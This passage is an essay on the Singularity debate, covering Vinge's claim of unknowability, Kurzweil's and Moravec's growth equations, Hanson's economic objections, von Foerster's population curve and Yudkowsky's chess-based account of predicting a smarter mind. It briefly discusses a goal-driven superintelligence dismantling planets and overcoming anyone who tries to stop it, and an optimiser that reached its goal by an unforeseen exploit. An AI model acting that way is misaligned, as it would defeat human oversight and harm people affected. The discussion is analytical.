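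Nielsen thought people could at least rule some things out. In 1982 physicists used only facts about quantum mechanics that had been familiar since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof applies to any future machine, however it works. Vinge had once suggested, possibly through a character in a story, that after the Singularity any goal would be attainable if a human could state it and someone could measure success. Vinge conceded that Nielsen had found clear exceptions.

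Such limits are only as reliable as the physics behind them, as Yudkowsky had told Naam in 1997. They also leave much about the future unknown, just as we can know that a traveller can't exceed the speed of light without knowing where she is going.

### Horizons that move

Other critics kept Vinge's idea of a limit to foresight but denied that the limit stayed in one place. Naam's "event fog" of October 1997 was an early version of this view. He pointed out that an extended curve of computing power might seem to shoot up to infinity, but he thought that whatever drove the growth was subject to constraints. He added the next day that he wasn't claiming any of them was unbreakable. He had noticed that technology often grows quickly until it approaches the limits of existing theory, then slows until someone produces a better one. If that pattern continued, people would have pauses in which to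 look around.

Yudkowsky's reply, that a superintelligence would soon be trillions of light years into the cloud, shows why fog can be almost as hard to see through as a wall. If a hundred metres of fog halves the light, a kilometre cuts it to about a thousandth and three kilometres to about a billionth. Some light always gets through, but soon too little to see by. Naam and Hanson were right that foresight fades gradually, but whether that helps depends on how much the world changes and how soon. That is why Hanson turned the debate to timing once Vinge had softened the word "unknowable".

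Chislenko's "Concept Horizon" of 1998 depends on the observer. He wrote that for most people the Singularity had already arrived, because they had no useful model of how technology and society were changing. More and smarter machines would leave them about as confused as they already were. But he thought large research organisations might build increasingly accurate models and predict the whole system better than anyone had before.

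Michael Lorrey went further in the September debate, arguing that the Singularity was "ALWAYS in the future" and that nobody would ever reach it. Progress would speed up, but people's intelligence would grow with it, letting them see far enough ahead to make up for the faster change. Whatever level they reached, they would consider themselves human and think the superhuman was still to come.

Sandberg said much the same in October 2000. Adrian Tymes had told the list that most of his friends no longer tried to predict their own lives even a year or two ahead, and that he was tempted to conclude the Singularity had begun. Sandberg thought these friends were giving up their own rationality. In his view, a Singularity would make things unknowable only "for people standing too far away from it". He called it an always receding horizon, but warned that the distances in time would be very short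 close to it.

In his 2002 exchange with Kurzweil, More combined the two halves of Sandberg's remark. He said that as progress accelerates, people can see fewer years ahead, but the date they can see to keeps moving later. Simple mathematics shows that both can be true.

Suppose people can always see ahead through the same amount of change. Call the pace of change today *v*₁ and the pace at the horizon *v*₂. As people live through some amount of change, the horizon advances by the same amount, so it moves *v*₁/*v*₂ years later for each year that passes. This ratio is always above zero, so the horizon never stops advancing. When change is speeding up, *v*₂ is larger than *v*₁, so the ratio is below one and people keep getting closer to the horizon.

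For example, suppose the pace doubles every ten years and people in 2000 can see 20 years ahead, to 2020. In 2010 they can see to 2023, in 2020 to 2028, and in 2040 only to the middle of 2042. Over those 40 years the horizon moves forward by more than 22 years, but the distance people can see ahead shrinks from 20 years to two and a half.

The example assumes that people's ability to take in change stays fixed. Lorrey assumed that it would grow about as fast as the pace of change, in which case the view would not shrink. Nobody in the debate had a way to measure either rate. Lorrey's assumption can also hold only for people who enhance themselves. For anyone else, the view will shrink to months and then to days, which is hardly better than seeing nothing ahead. Vinge did not dispute this, since he had agreed that "horizon" was the right word for someone who became greater than human on the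 way. More also conceded to Vinge that posthuman life would probably be largely, if not completely, incomprehensible to today's humans.

### Stock markets and weather

Hanson invited the computer scientist Nick Szabo to comment in 1998, but Szabo did not. More than a decade later, he wrote a blog post attacking the whole idea of the Singularity. He argued that if the Singularity is a point past which people can't predict, then the stock market is a rolling singularity, as are most aspects of the weather and many quantum events. Since futurists were already bad at predicting, he asked what was supposed to be new about an unpredictable future.

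A commenter answered that people can predict a great deal about markets and weather. Investors can't reliably say whether share prices will rise tomorrow, but they know roughly how wrong their predictions are likely to be. If prices typically move about one per cent a day, and each day's move is independent of the last, the typical movement over *n* days is about √*n* per cent, or 10 per cent over a hundred days. Weather forecasters can't say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but they know July will be warmer than January. The commenter noted that climate scientists argue about a few degrees of warming, not a million.

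People can't predict what markets or the weather will do, but they do know the range of outcomes. Vinge claimed that after superintelligence they would not know the range either, so these examples don't show that his kind of ignorance is ordinary.

Szabo gave better examples in the discussion under his post. He asked how many people in the 1440s had envisioned a society in which most people could read, and how many in the early 1950s had foreseen life after the sexual revolution. People at the time did not have the right range of possibilities in mind. Such changes, he wrote, were "unpredictably unpredictable, not predictably unpredictable". They happened over time, and he saw no reason to call them singularities. Another participant thought the Singularity would be more like the invention of language, which no creature without language could have imagined. Szabo replied that qualitative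 changes of this kind had been happening for a very long time.

These examples count against any claim that superintelligence would be the first development people could not forecast, but much less against Vinge's view by September 1998 that progress would become less understandable than before. A change as large as language, arriving within one lifetime, would fit Vinge's description whether or not Szabo agreed to call it a Singularity.

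Szabo was also willing to predict further ahead than any market analyst. He wrote that all growth that looks exponential must level off unless someone discovers new physics, because the matter within reach can grow no faster than the cube of the time. A civilisation that spreads at a steady speed reaches eight times as much space in 2,000 years as in 1,000. By contrast, an economy that doubled every 20 years would grow about a million billion times in the second of those millennia. The limit applies to superintelligences as much as to people, so Szabo's own argument, like Bostrom's and Nielsen's, supports the view that some things about a future with superintelligences can be predicted.

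### Three meanings of "unknowable"

People on Vinge's side can accept Bostrom's expanding sphere and Szabo's limit and still feel they have learned almost nothing. Most people who ask about the future want to know what living there would be like. An astronomer in another galaxy could plot the sphere's radius for thousands of years without finding out whether anyone lived inside it or whether they were happy.

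The critics and Vinge were often answering different questions, because "unknowable" can apply to at least three things:

- **Its actions.** People may be unable to say what a superintelligence will do next, or how it will do it.
- **Its broad outcomes.** They may be unable to say what state the world will end up in, even roughly.
- **What it is like to live in.** They may be unable to imagine the experience of those who are there.

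In Bostrom's example of a mind that makes park benches, anyone who knew its goal could predict that it would fill the universe with benches, but not which planet it would dismantle first or how it would deal with anyone who tried to stop it. They would also have no idea what being such a mind was like, or whether it was like anything.

People can predict what will happen without knowing what an experience is like, and the reverse is also true. Zoologists can predict where bats will roost and what they will hunt, but not what it is like to find a moth by its echo. Investors know what it is like to be an investor, but this doesn't let them predict tomorrow's stock prices.

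Vinge's argument from superhuman minds to an unknowable future is strongest for specific actions, since a forecaster who could work out a superintelligence's every move would have to think as well as it does. The critics were most convincing about broad outcomes, because physics, competition and the builders' values can each rule some out. Most of their forecasts were conditional, however. Economic reasoning applies if there are several superintelligences, and the track hypothesis applies if the builders get the values right. A forecaster who doesn't know which condition will hold can list possible futures but has only weak grounds for choosing among them, though even that is more informative than Porter's coin.

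The critics conceded the most about what the future would be like to live in. Bostrom wrote that even someone who knew the universe would be full of pleasure might have no intuitive grasp of how such extreme bliss would feel. In this sense, he wrote, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. But he insisted that this need not stop anyone from usefully predicting much of what posthumans would think and do.

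Vinge himself suggested, in answer to Nielsen, that people might not recognise a superhuman creation as an intelligence and might take it for "just another force of nature". They could then chart patterns in its behaviour without suspecting that it had a mind.

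## Kurzweil's case that the curve can be followed, and the mathematics of wall and surge

Ray Kurzweil measured how fast technology had improved, found that the measurements lay on smooth curves, and extended the curves to make his forecasts. This method didn't require him to guess what a superintelligence would want. He published the full argument in a March 2001 essay, "The Law of Accelerating Returns", and gave a shorter version that month in a talk for the online magazine Edge. If he was right, people could put a date on the Singularity and say something about the years after it.

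### The law of accelerating returns

Under Kurzweil's law, each generation of technology gives people better tools for making the next, so progress accelerates. In the Edge talk, Kurzweil said that the rate of progress was doubling every decade. He estimated that the twentieth century's progress was equal to about 25 years at the 2001 rate, and that the twenty-first century's would be equal to about 20,000.

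These figures follow roughly from the doubling. If the rate doubles smoothly every ten years, the twenty-first century brings about 14,800 years of progress at the starting rate. Using each decade's final rate for the whole decade gives about 20,000. Either way, the century brings about a thousand times as much progress as the one before. But nobody has a unit for progress in general, so the figures only illustrate the assumption and aren't evidence for it.

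Kurzweil had much better evidence for computers, where he could measure calculations per second per thousand dollars. He traced this number back to 1900 through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. When engineers could improve one technology no further, another had replaced it. He expected chips to reach their limit in about 12 years, when transistors would be a few atoms wide, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

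To turn the curve into dates, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. According to the dates published in his 2002 exchange with More, a thousand dollars would buy that much computing around 2023 and as much as all human brains combined around 2049. He placed the Singularity at about 2045. He said that even a large error in the brain estimate would move the dates by only a few years. His formula supports this, since a brain that does a thousand times more calculations a second than he estimated would move the first date from 2023 to 2032.

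Kurzweil expected people to keep up by merging with the machines. Billions of tiny devices would travel through the bloodstream into the brain and multiply its hundred trillion connections by a million. He said people who refused the devices would hardly notice the Singularity, because the machines would seem to them like "transcendent servants" and would use only a tiny part of their thinking to look after these people. This concedes a good deal to Vinge, because the unenhanced would live comfortably but couldn't see the main activity of their world.

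Alexander Chislenko had already objected to this kind of forecast in the 1998 debate. He recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as big as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. Chislenko called such projections mental exercises unless someone analysed the mechanism behind them. He also suspected people of picking which curves to follow. They had been excited about population until its growth slowed, then about energy, then about space travel, and by 1998 about computers. Kurzweil could answer the second objection because he had followed a single measure through five technologies. He tried to answer the first by using equations to supply a mechanism.

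### Kurzweil's equations

Let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and *V* the power of the computers it can build. Kurzweil assumed that computers do the work of finding new knowledge, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to their power. Leaving out constants,

d*W*/d*t* = *V*

The result depends on how much computing power a given amount of knowledge provides. Kurzweil first assumed that the two are proportional, so *V* = *W* and d*W*/d*t* = *W*. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, which means it grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals, and the model has no wall.

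His data showed something faster. By his count, computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by its end. He explained this by adding *N*, the amount of money people spend on computing, which was itself growing exponentially. Now d*W*/d*t* = *N* × *V*. The solution, he wrote, was a "double exponential", in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. He printed it as

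*V* = *Ca* × (*Cb*^(*Cc* × *t*))^(*Cd* × *t*)

where *Ca*, *Cb*, *Cc* and *Cd* are constants.

This formula is an exponential of *t*², not a double exponential, because raising a power to a further power multiplies the exponents. For *t* = 10, (2^*t*)^*t* is 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits, while a double exponential such as 2^(2^*t*) is 2¹⁰²⁴, which has 309.

The mistake is only in the solution, because the equation Kurzweil started from does give a double exponential. If *N* = exp(*t*), where exp(*t*) is 2.718… raised to the power *t*, then d*W*/d*t* = exp(*t*) × *W*. Starting from *W* = 1, the solution is *W* = exp(exp(*t*) − 1). The mistake did not affect his dates, which come from a formula he fitted to the historical data, also a true double exponential. On the fitted curve, computing power doubles every 4.1 years in 1900, every 2.2 years in 1950, every 1.2 years in 2000 and about every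 eight months by 2050. The doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, which is the mathematical form of what More called a surge.

### Moravec's wall

Moravec thought Kurzweil had been too cautious about the effect of knowledge. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) argued that the gains from innovations multiply. Suppose one engineer finds an algorithm that gets the same result with half the computation, another designs a processor that does twice as much with the same number of gates, and a third fits twice as many gates into the same space. Together they make the computer eight times as powerful. If every addition to knowledge multiplies power in this way, then *V* = exp(*W*).

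Moravec worked through three cases. In the first, a fixed number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace without help from computers. Then *W* = *t* and *V* = exp(*t*), which is ordinary Moore's law.

In the second, computers do all the research, so d*W*/d*t* = exp(*W*). Moving everything with *W* to one side gives exp(−*W*) d*W* = d*t*, and integrating gives *W* = log(−1/*t*), if one counts time so that the constant drops out. The power of computers is then

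*V* = −1/*t*

Time is negative here and counts up towards zero. When *t* is −1, *V* is 1. At −0.1 it is 10, at −0.01 it is 100, and at *t* = 0 it is infinite, so the curve has a wall at a definite date.

In the third case, which Moravec thought the most realistic, people work steadily while computers gradually overtake them. Then d*W*/d*t* = 1 + *V*, and the solution is *V* = 1/(exp(−*t*) − 1). This is almost exactly Moore's law long before *t* = 0 and almost exactly −1/*t* close to *t* = 0.

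In the third case, studying the curve would give little warning of a wall. If computing power doubles every two years while people do nearly all the research, it is only about 5 per cent above the ordinary Moore's law curve less than nine years before it becomes infinite. No historical record of computing is precise enough to show a difference that small, so someone plotting the data would see a smooth exponential and extend it past the date when the curve ends in this model.

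Moravec soon decided that *V* = exp(*W*) was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it, and a larger stock takes longer to search. He tried weaker assumptions, such as *V* = exp(√*W*), which still produced the infinity. It disappeared with *V* = *W*, Kurzweil's original assumption, but returned with *V* = *W*².

He had a plausible reason for *V* = *W*². The power of each computer and the number of computers might both grow in proportion to knowledge, which would make total power proportional to knowledge squared. Kurzweil's double exponential also includes better computers and more of them, but Kurzweil let spending rise at a fixed exponential rate, whatever the computers discovered, and got a surge. If spending instead rises with knowledge, because the gains from computing pay for more computers, the same equation produces a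 wall.

Kurzweil noticed how easily the formulas ran to infinity and concluded that "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions" separated the wall from the surge. He said he found the wall hard to imagine, so he stayed with the surge and assumed that the formulas stopped just short of infinity. That is a reasonable assumption about the world, but neither his equations nor his data support it.

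### How little it takes to make a wall

In 1999 Moravec found the cases between *V* = *W* and *V* = *W*² too hard to analyse. Moravec (2003) gave a simple answer in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showing that any power of *W* even slightly above one produces a wall.

Take d*W*/d*t* = *W*^(1 + *ε*), where *ε* is a small positive number, and start from *W* = 1 at *t* = 0. Dividing by the right-hand side and integrating gives

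(1 − *W*^(−*ε*))/*ε* = *t*

As *W* grows without limit, *W*^(−*ε*) shrinks to zero and the left side approaches 1/*ε*. *W* therefore becomes infinite at *t* = 1/*ε*, which is *t* = 1 if *ε* is 1 and *t* = 10 if *ε* is 0.1. Making *ε* smaller moves this wall further away, but *W* still becomes infinite at a finite time unless *ε* is 0.

The same reasoning gives a general test for a wall. If knowledge *W* grows at the rate *f*(*W*), the time it takes to get from *W* = 1 to infinity is the integral of d*W*/*f*(*W*) between those limits, and there is a wall if and only if that time is finite. The integral is like the total time for a journey, found by dividing the length of each stretch of road by the traveller's speed there and adding up the results. Here the road is infinitely long, but the total time is still finite if the speed rises fast enough.

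For *f*(*W*) = *W*, the integral is log *W*, which grows forever, so the exponential has no wall. Moravec next tried *f*(*W*) = *W*(1 + log *W*), which grows only slightly faster than *W*. It gives exp(exp(*t*) − 1), the double exponential that Kurzweil should have printed, which also has no wall. Squaring the factor 1 + log *W* makes the total time for *W* to become infinite exactly 1, so this version does have a wall.

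The table compares an exponential, a double exponential and a curve with a wall at *t* = 10, all starting from 1. The large numbers are approximate.

| *t* | Exponential: *f* = *W* | Double exponential: *f* = *W*(1 + log *W*) | Wall: *f* = *W*^1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 148 | 10⁶⁴ | 1,024 |
| 9 | 8,103 | 10³⁵¹⁹ | 10 billion |
| 10 | 22,026 | 10⁹⁵⁶⁶ | infinite |

At *t* = 1, the curve with a wall is barely distinguishable from the exponential, so anyone dating the wall from data like these would have to measure *ε* very accurately. If knowledge initially doubles every two years, the wall is about 29 years away for *ε* = 0.1 and 58 years away for *ε* = 0.05.

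The double exponential never becomes infinite, yet surprisingly it is far ahead of the wall curve for practically the whole time. At *t* = 9 the wall curve, though about to become infinite, has reached only ten billion, while the double exponential has passed any number that could describe something in the physical universe. People living on a surge curve could therefore lose track of events well before people living on a wall curve did, so whether an equation contains an infinity is a poor guide to how bewildering the change would be.

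### When each improvement is harder than the last

Yudkowsky opened "Staring into the Singularity" with a series of ever shorter doublings that reaches infinity by simple arithmetic. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes the first lines, which go from a doubling every two years, to every two years of work, to every two "subjective" years of work, meaning years as the researcher experiences them.

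An AI running twice as fast does two years' work in one, so the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on. The first *n* doublings take 4 − 4/2^*n* years in total and make computers 2^*n* times as fast as at the start. After *t* years, the speed is therefore 4/(4 − *t*) times the starting speed. This is Moravec's −1/*t* in different units, with the wall at four years.

The series soon becomes physically impossible. After 20 doublings, only two minutes remain for all the rest. The forty-first doubling would have to take 57 microseconds. Light travels about 17 kilometres in that time, so the AI could not send the new design to a factory farther away than that.

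The calculation also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Hanson disputed this in his comment for the 1998 debate, arguing that people make the easy improvements first, so the remaining ones get harder. Students learn how to learn, but after a certain point they still gain less and less from schooling. Computers had made engineers much more capable over several decades, but Moore's law had not sped up, because the engineers' design problems had become harder too.

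Suppose each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before. The AI also works twice as fast each time, so every doubling takes two years and there is no wall. More generally, if each doubling takes *k* times as much work as the last, each interval is *k*/2 times as long as the last, and for *k* below 2 the intervals add up to 4/(2 − *k*) years. The total is Yudkowsky's four years when *k* = 1, eight years when *k* = 1.5 and forty when *k* = 1.9. When *k* = 3, the first three intervals are 2, 3 and 4.5 years, and progress keeps slowing down.

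So Hanson's objection removes the wall only if the work grows fast enough, and Moore's law doesn't show that it does. The engineers had faster computers but thought no faster themselves. If better computers had helped them only a little, a small increase in difficulty would have been enough to hold progress steady, and an increase that small would not stop AIs whose thinking doubled in speed. In a later essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asked how much Moore's law would slow if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they had sealed machines from 2018. He admitted he couldn't answer, since he didn't work at Intel.

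Chess offers some evidence about how performance responds to better hardware and algorithms. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy plots the strength of chess programs from the 1980s onwards on the Elo scale, on which a player 100 points ahead expects to win 64 per cent of the time. The line is almost straight for more than thirty years, although both the hardware and the algorithms improved exponentially. The post presents this as evidence against Good's intelligence explosion, since huge improvements in both produced only steady gains in playing strength. However, the Elo scale is logarithmic, and each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a straight line in Elo points means exponential growth in the odds. The chess programs were also not designing their successors, so the graph can't show what happens when a system's gains feed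 back into the research that improves it.

### Factories, economies and other brakes

Max More raised a different objection to Kurzweil's curves. He pointed out that companies took decades to reorganise around computers, and that whatever improves slowly holds back whatever improves fast. He could not express this effect in an equation, but guessed that it might delay the transition by two years or by twenty.

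Adding a fixed delay to each step of Yudkowsky's series removes the wall. Suppose each doubling takes two years of thinking, which gets faster with each doubling, and one day in a factory, which doesn't. The thinking still takes less than four years in total, but a thousand doublings also take a thousand days in the factory. After a little over four years, computers settle into doubling about once a day.

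Any fixed delay, however short, removes the infinity in this way, much as Benford's "resistive term" was supposed to. The curve is then finite at every date, but it can still reach impossible values. Doubling daily for a year would multiply computing power by about 10¹¹⁰, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Hanson thought the whole exercise ignored what economists already knew. In November 1999 Hal Finney told the Extropians list about Moravec's equations and added that diminishing returns and the friction of coordinating so many computers would undermine them. Bill Brown disagreed, at least for the near future. He wrote that making computers faster was more like making factories more efficient than like making aeroplanes faster, because engineers who met one obstacle had many ways round it. Hanson replied that anyone can write equations with or without singularities,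 and that people should use the ones that have best explained economic growth so far.

He gave the list a standard example in which output grows at a rate equal to the product of several factors, such as machines, labour and knowledge, each raised to a power below one. Adding more of a single factor therefore helps less and less. But if the powers add up to more than one, increasing all the factors together brings increasing returns.

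Some invented numbers show how AI could matter here. Suppose the power is 0.4 for machines, 0.6 for labour and 0.1 for knowledge. As long as the number of workers is fixed, only machines and knowledge grow with the economy. Their powers add up to 0.5, so growth slows down. If machines learn to do the labour, all three factors grow with output and the powers add up to 1.1. Output then follows the equation with *ε* = 0.1 and reaches a wall at *t* = 10. Hanson's key question was whether a new technology pushes the sum above 1, and economists can't answer it by studying a period in which no machine could replace a worker completely.

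The year before, Hanson (1998) had argued in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* that production needs so many inputs, from land and raw materials to trained staff and regulators' approval, that greatly improving one of them achieves little. Even free electricity generation would make only a small difference at first, because by his account most of the price of electricity covers delivery. To make the whole economy grow explosively, a technology would have to raise the return on the worst investment that anyone still thinks worth making.

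In the standard version of Hanson's own model, growth also becomes infinite, at the point where the share of the world's capital used to make more capital equals the share of an investment's return that the investor keeps. He assumed that investors keep 50 per cent of the return, and estimated that the share of capital used to make more capital had risen from 7 per cent in 1750 to 34 per cent in 1995. His equations give growth per person of 2 per cent a year when that share is 34 per cent, 13 per cent when it is 45 per cent and over 150 per cent when it is 49.5 per cent. Hanson concluded that the economy had a fast mode, which it might enter in about a century and a half if people kept finding enough good investments, but he did not conclude that growth would ever be infinite.

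Researchers still argue about the same balance, now in AI research. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, devotes much of *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* to *r*, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research put into it doubles. If *r* is 1, each doubling in efficiency takes twice the work of the last and progress stays steady. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates *r* at 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and puts the chance of acceleration at about 60 per cent. At the median, each doubling in efficiency needs about 1.8 times the work of the one before.

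Much of this is informed guesswork, and the range includes both a slowdown and an explosion. Forethought also estimates that, once AI can fully automate AI research, the software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it came close to its limits. With such a limit, even a high *r* produces a surge that ends, though the equation for a wall might describe the early part of the surge quite well.

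### Friday, 13 November 2026

One famous curve with a wall has already passed its date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, collected 24 estimates of the world's population since the time of Christ. They found that the estimates fitted

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The typical error was only about 7 per cent. The formula becomes infinite when *t* reaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, a Friday. The uncertainty was plus or minus five and a half years, so the exact day was a joke.

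They expected such a curve because people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may find better ways to feed itself. Animals in a crowded place instead compete for food, and their growth slows as their numbers rise. If the growth rate per person rises roughly in proportion to the number of people, total growth is proportional to *N*², as in Moravec's case of *V* = *W*², and a wall follows. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* extends this to any growth law of the form *N*^(1 + *δ*) with positive *δ*. It also gives an example of a wall where the population is still finite at the critical date and only its growth rate is infinite.

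The forecast seemed to become more reliable as data accumulated. The three engineers calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) told readers that von Foerster did not believe the population would become infinite. He wanted to draw attention to the case for limiting births.

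At first, the population grew faster than the formula required. The formula implies growth of about 1.6 per cent in 1963. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) gives the actual rate that year as over 2 per cent, the highest ever. Growth then fell to below 1 per cent by 2020, when the formula required about 15 per cent. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Because of its early lead, the population stayed ahead of the curve until around 1993, as IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reported when the formula's date arrived. For 2024 the formula gives more than 60 billion people, but the actual population was 8.2 billion.

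The curve still described the past well. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) plots one divided by the population, which turns a curve of this kind into a straight line that falls to zero at the wall. The points from 1700 to 2000 lie close to such a line, which reaches zero in 2030. The points before 1700 do not lie on it, although von Foerster thought his formula held for the whole of history. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) also finds that the doomsday curve best describes the first 290 years of the Industrial Revolution, and that the population then turned away from it over the last six decades. The turn therefore began at about the time the formula was published.

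### What an infinite point shows

Nothing became infinite on 13 November 2026, and the formula could not have been used to predict what would happen instead. It assumed that more people always means faster growth per person, which stopped being true about sixty years before the wall, when families chose to have fewer children. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's curve as an approximation to a more general growth equation. The approximation is valid only while a term proportional to the population is small. Near the wall the population is large, so the approximation stops being valid before the curve reaches infinity.

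If a model reaches infinity at some date, it must therefore fail before then, but this does not show how it will fail or that nobody can find a better model. Demographers who study births and deaths age by age have made forecasts beyond 2026. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) forecasts that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion around the mid-2080s. That forecast may turn out wrong, but it includes no unusual change in November 2026.

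This undermines Kurzweil's 2002 argument that an infinite rate of change would be an "inherent barrier" to foresight. The barrier exists only if one keeps using the equation. Moravec's −1/*t* gives a negative computing power just after *t* = 0, which means that the equation must include something it left out, such as the time it takes to build a factory. Nobody would take the negative value as a forecast or as proof that forecasting is impossible.

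Vinge could accept all of this, since he had meant only that a model fails. His further claim, that people would be unable to understand the model that replaced it, is about human minds, which no growth equation represents.

Kurzweil's smooth curves can't refute that claim either. A double exponential has a value for every date, so he could predict how many calculations a thousand dollars would buy in 2049. But that number would be the same whether the machines were curing diseases, running Bostrom's park-bench factories or doing something people have no word for.

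## How far a lesser mind can predict a greater one

The underlying disagreement between Vinge and his critics was about whether people must reproduce a mind's thinking to predict what that mind will bring about. Kurzweil's curves can't settle this, but chess is a better test because programs have been beating the best human players for almost thirty years.

In a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Yudkowsky sorted Singularity thought into schools and used chess to illustrate the event-horizon school's strong claim. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. To know where Deep Blue would move, he wrote, you must play at its level. Anyone who could predict all its moves could make the same moves in their own games and play just as well. The engineers who built it therefore gave up the ability to predict its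 moves, but they still knew it would try to win and had good reason to think it might succeed.

In two blog posts of October 2008, Yudkowsky explained how people can know so much about the result while knowing so little about the moves. At seventeen he had wanted to emphasize the "utter incomprehensibility" of greater minds, but at twenty-nine he wrote that he had devoted his life to situations in which people can know the consequence of actions they cannot predict.

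### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves. If asked to guess either player's next move, he could only choose the best move he could find himself, so he would give the same answer for both. He still believes that Kasparov is the better player, and can make the testable prediction that Kasparov will probably win.

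The Elo rating system puts a number on this belief. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Under the Elo system, a chess player's expected score against an equal opponent is 0.5. It rises to 0.76 with a 200-point rating advantage, about 0.91 with 400 points and 0.99 with 800. Leaving draws aside, a player 400 points ahead will win a best-of-five match more than 99 times in 100. A person who doesn't even know how the pieces move can forecast the result from the two ratings, but predicting the moves is far harder. Someone who could guess each of the champion's moves correctly half the time would have about one chance in a trillion of getting forty in a row.

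Guesses about each move in a game do not determine the forecast of its result. Yudkowsky's other post, *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), shows this with a randomised chess player. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on an explanatory website to which Yudkowsky contributed, gives a version with Deep Blue. At each of Deep Blue's turns, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using the probabilities you would write down. You then have the same expectations about each machine's next move, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. One blunder can be enough to lose, and if your list gives blunders a total probability of 2 per cent at each turn, RandomBlue has a 55 per cent chance of making at least one in forty moves.

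A surprising move also means opposite things from the two machines. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, and you should expect to lose sooner. The same move from RandomBlue is probably just a bad random draw that improves your chances.

Arbital calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty. As a program gets more intelligent, people become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome. Only reasoners with limited computing power can be in this state, because one with unlimited power could work out where every sequence of moves leads. Although the idea is named after Vinge, the entry presents it as a rejection of the view that people can know nothing about minds greater than their own.

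### What the forecast depends on

Yudkowsky also gave the everyday example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict the individual turns, but he can predict that the car will end up at the airport, and he would predict the same if the friend lived elsewhere in the city. To make this prediction, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, knows the roads, and can plan well enough to get him there.

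Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* found this unremarkable. One pointed out that a pinball ends up in the hole at the bottom whatever it hits on the way. Another reader replied that if you know how likely the ball is to bounce each way at each point, you can work out that it will reach the bottom. Knowing how likely Kasparov is to make each move isn't enough to predict that he will win, because you also need to know that he is trying to.

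A third reader compared the driver to a thermostat set to 20°C. Anyone can say how warm the room will be, even though nobody can say when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The comparison is fair and counts against Vinge's strong claim, because people rely on such forecasts every day. But they know the thermostat's target temperature because someone chose it.

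Evidence of skill is of very little use for prediction if people don't know the goal. Suppose a gambler has paid a player with a 400-point advantage either to win or to lose, you think the two equally likely, and the player can lose on purpose as reliably as win. The expected score is the average of 0.91 and 0.09, which is 0.5, and it is still 0.5 with an 800-point advantage. If you are sure of the goal but wrong about it, the player's extra skill makes your forecast worse. Bostrom's track hypothesis has the same weakness.

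Evidence of the greater mind's skill may also be missing. A chess rating summarises past games, but the first superintelligence will have no record in most of the things it might try. Its builders would have to judge its abilities from its design or its performance on other tasks.

In an example from Arbital, people find a giant alien machine and can infer some of what its builders needed without knowing its purpose. Its metal pipes suggest that the builders needed parts that would keep their shape, and its superconducting cables suggest that they needed to move electricity efficiently. Energy and materials are useful for almost any goal, so a forecaster can be more confident that a superintelligence would gather them than about what it would ultimately do with them.

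Even a forecaster who knows the goal may fail to foresee the side effects of pursuing it. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe an experiment that Bird and Layzell published in 2002. The researchers used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by varying them and keeping the best, to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm was far less intelligent than the researchers, but it surprised them with a design that used tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Someone who knew the goal could have predicted that the winning design would produce a regular signal, but not that it would be a radio.

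Such surprises matter less in chess, because people usually care about the result and the rules limit what can happen along the way. Yudkowsky (2015) noted in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board but knows that it won't knock the board over. Nobody has a comparable set of rules for what a superintelligence could do in the world. Someone who asks what life will be like after superintelligence is asking mostly about side effects, which are the hardest thing to predict from its goals.

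### Yampolskiy's proof

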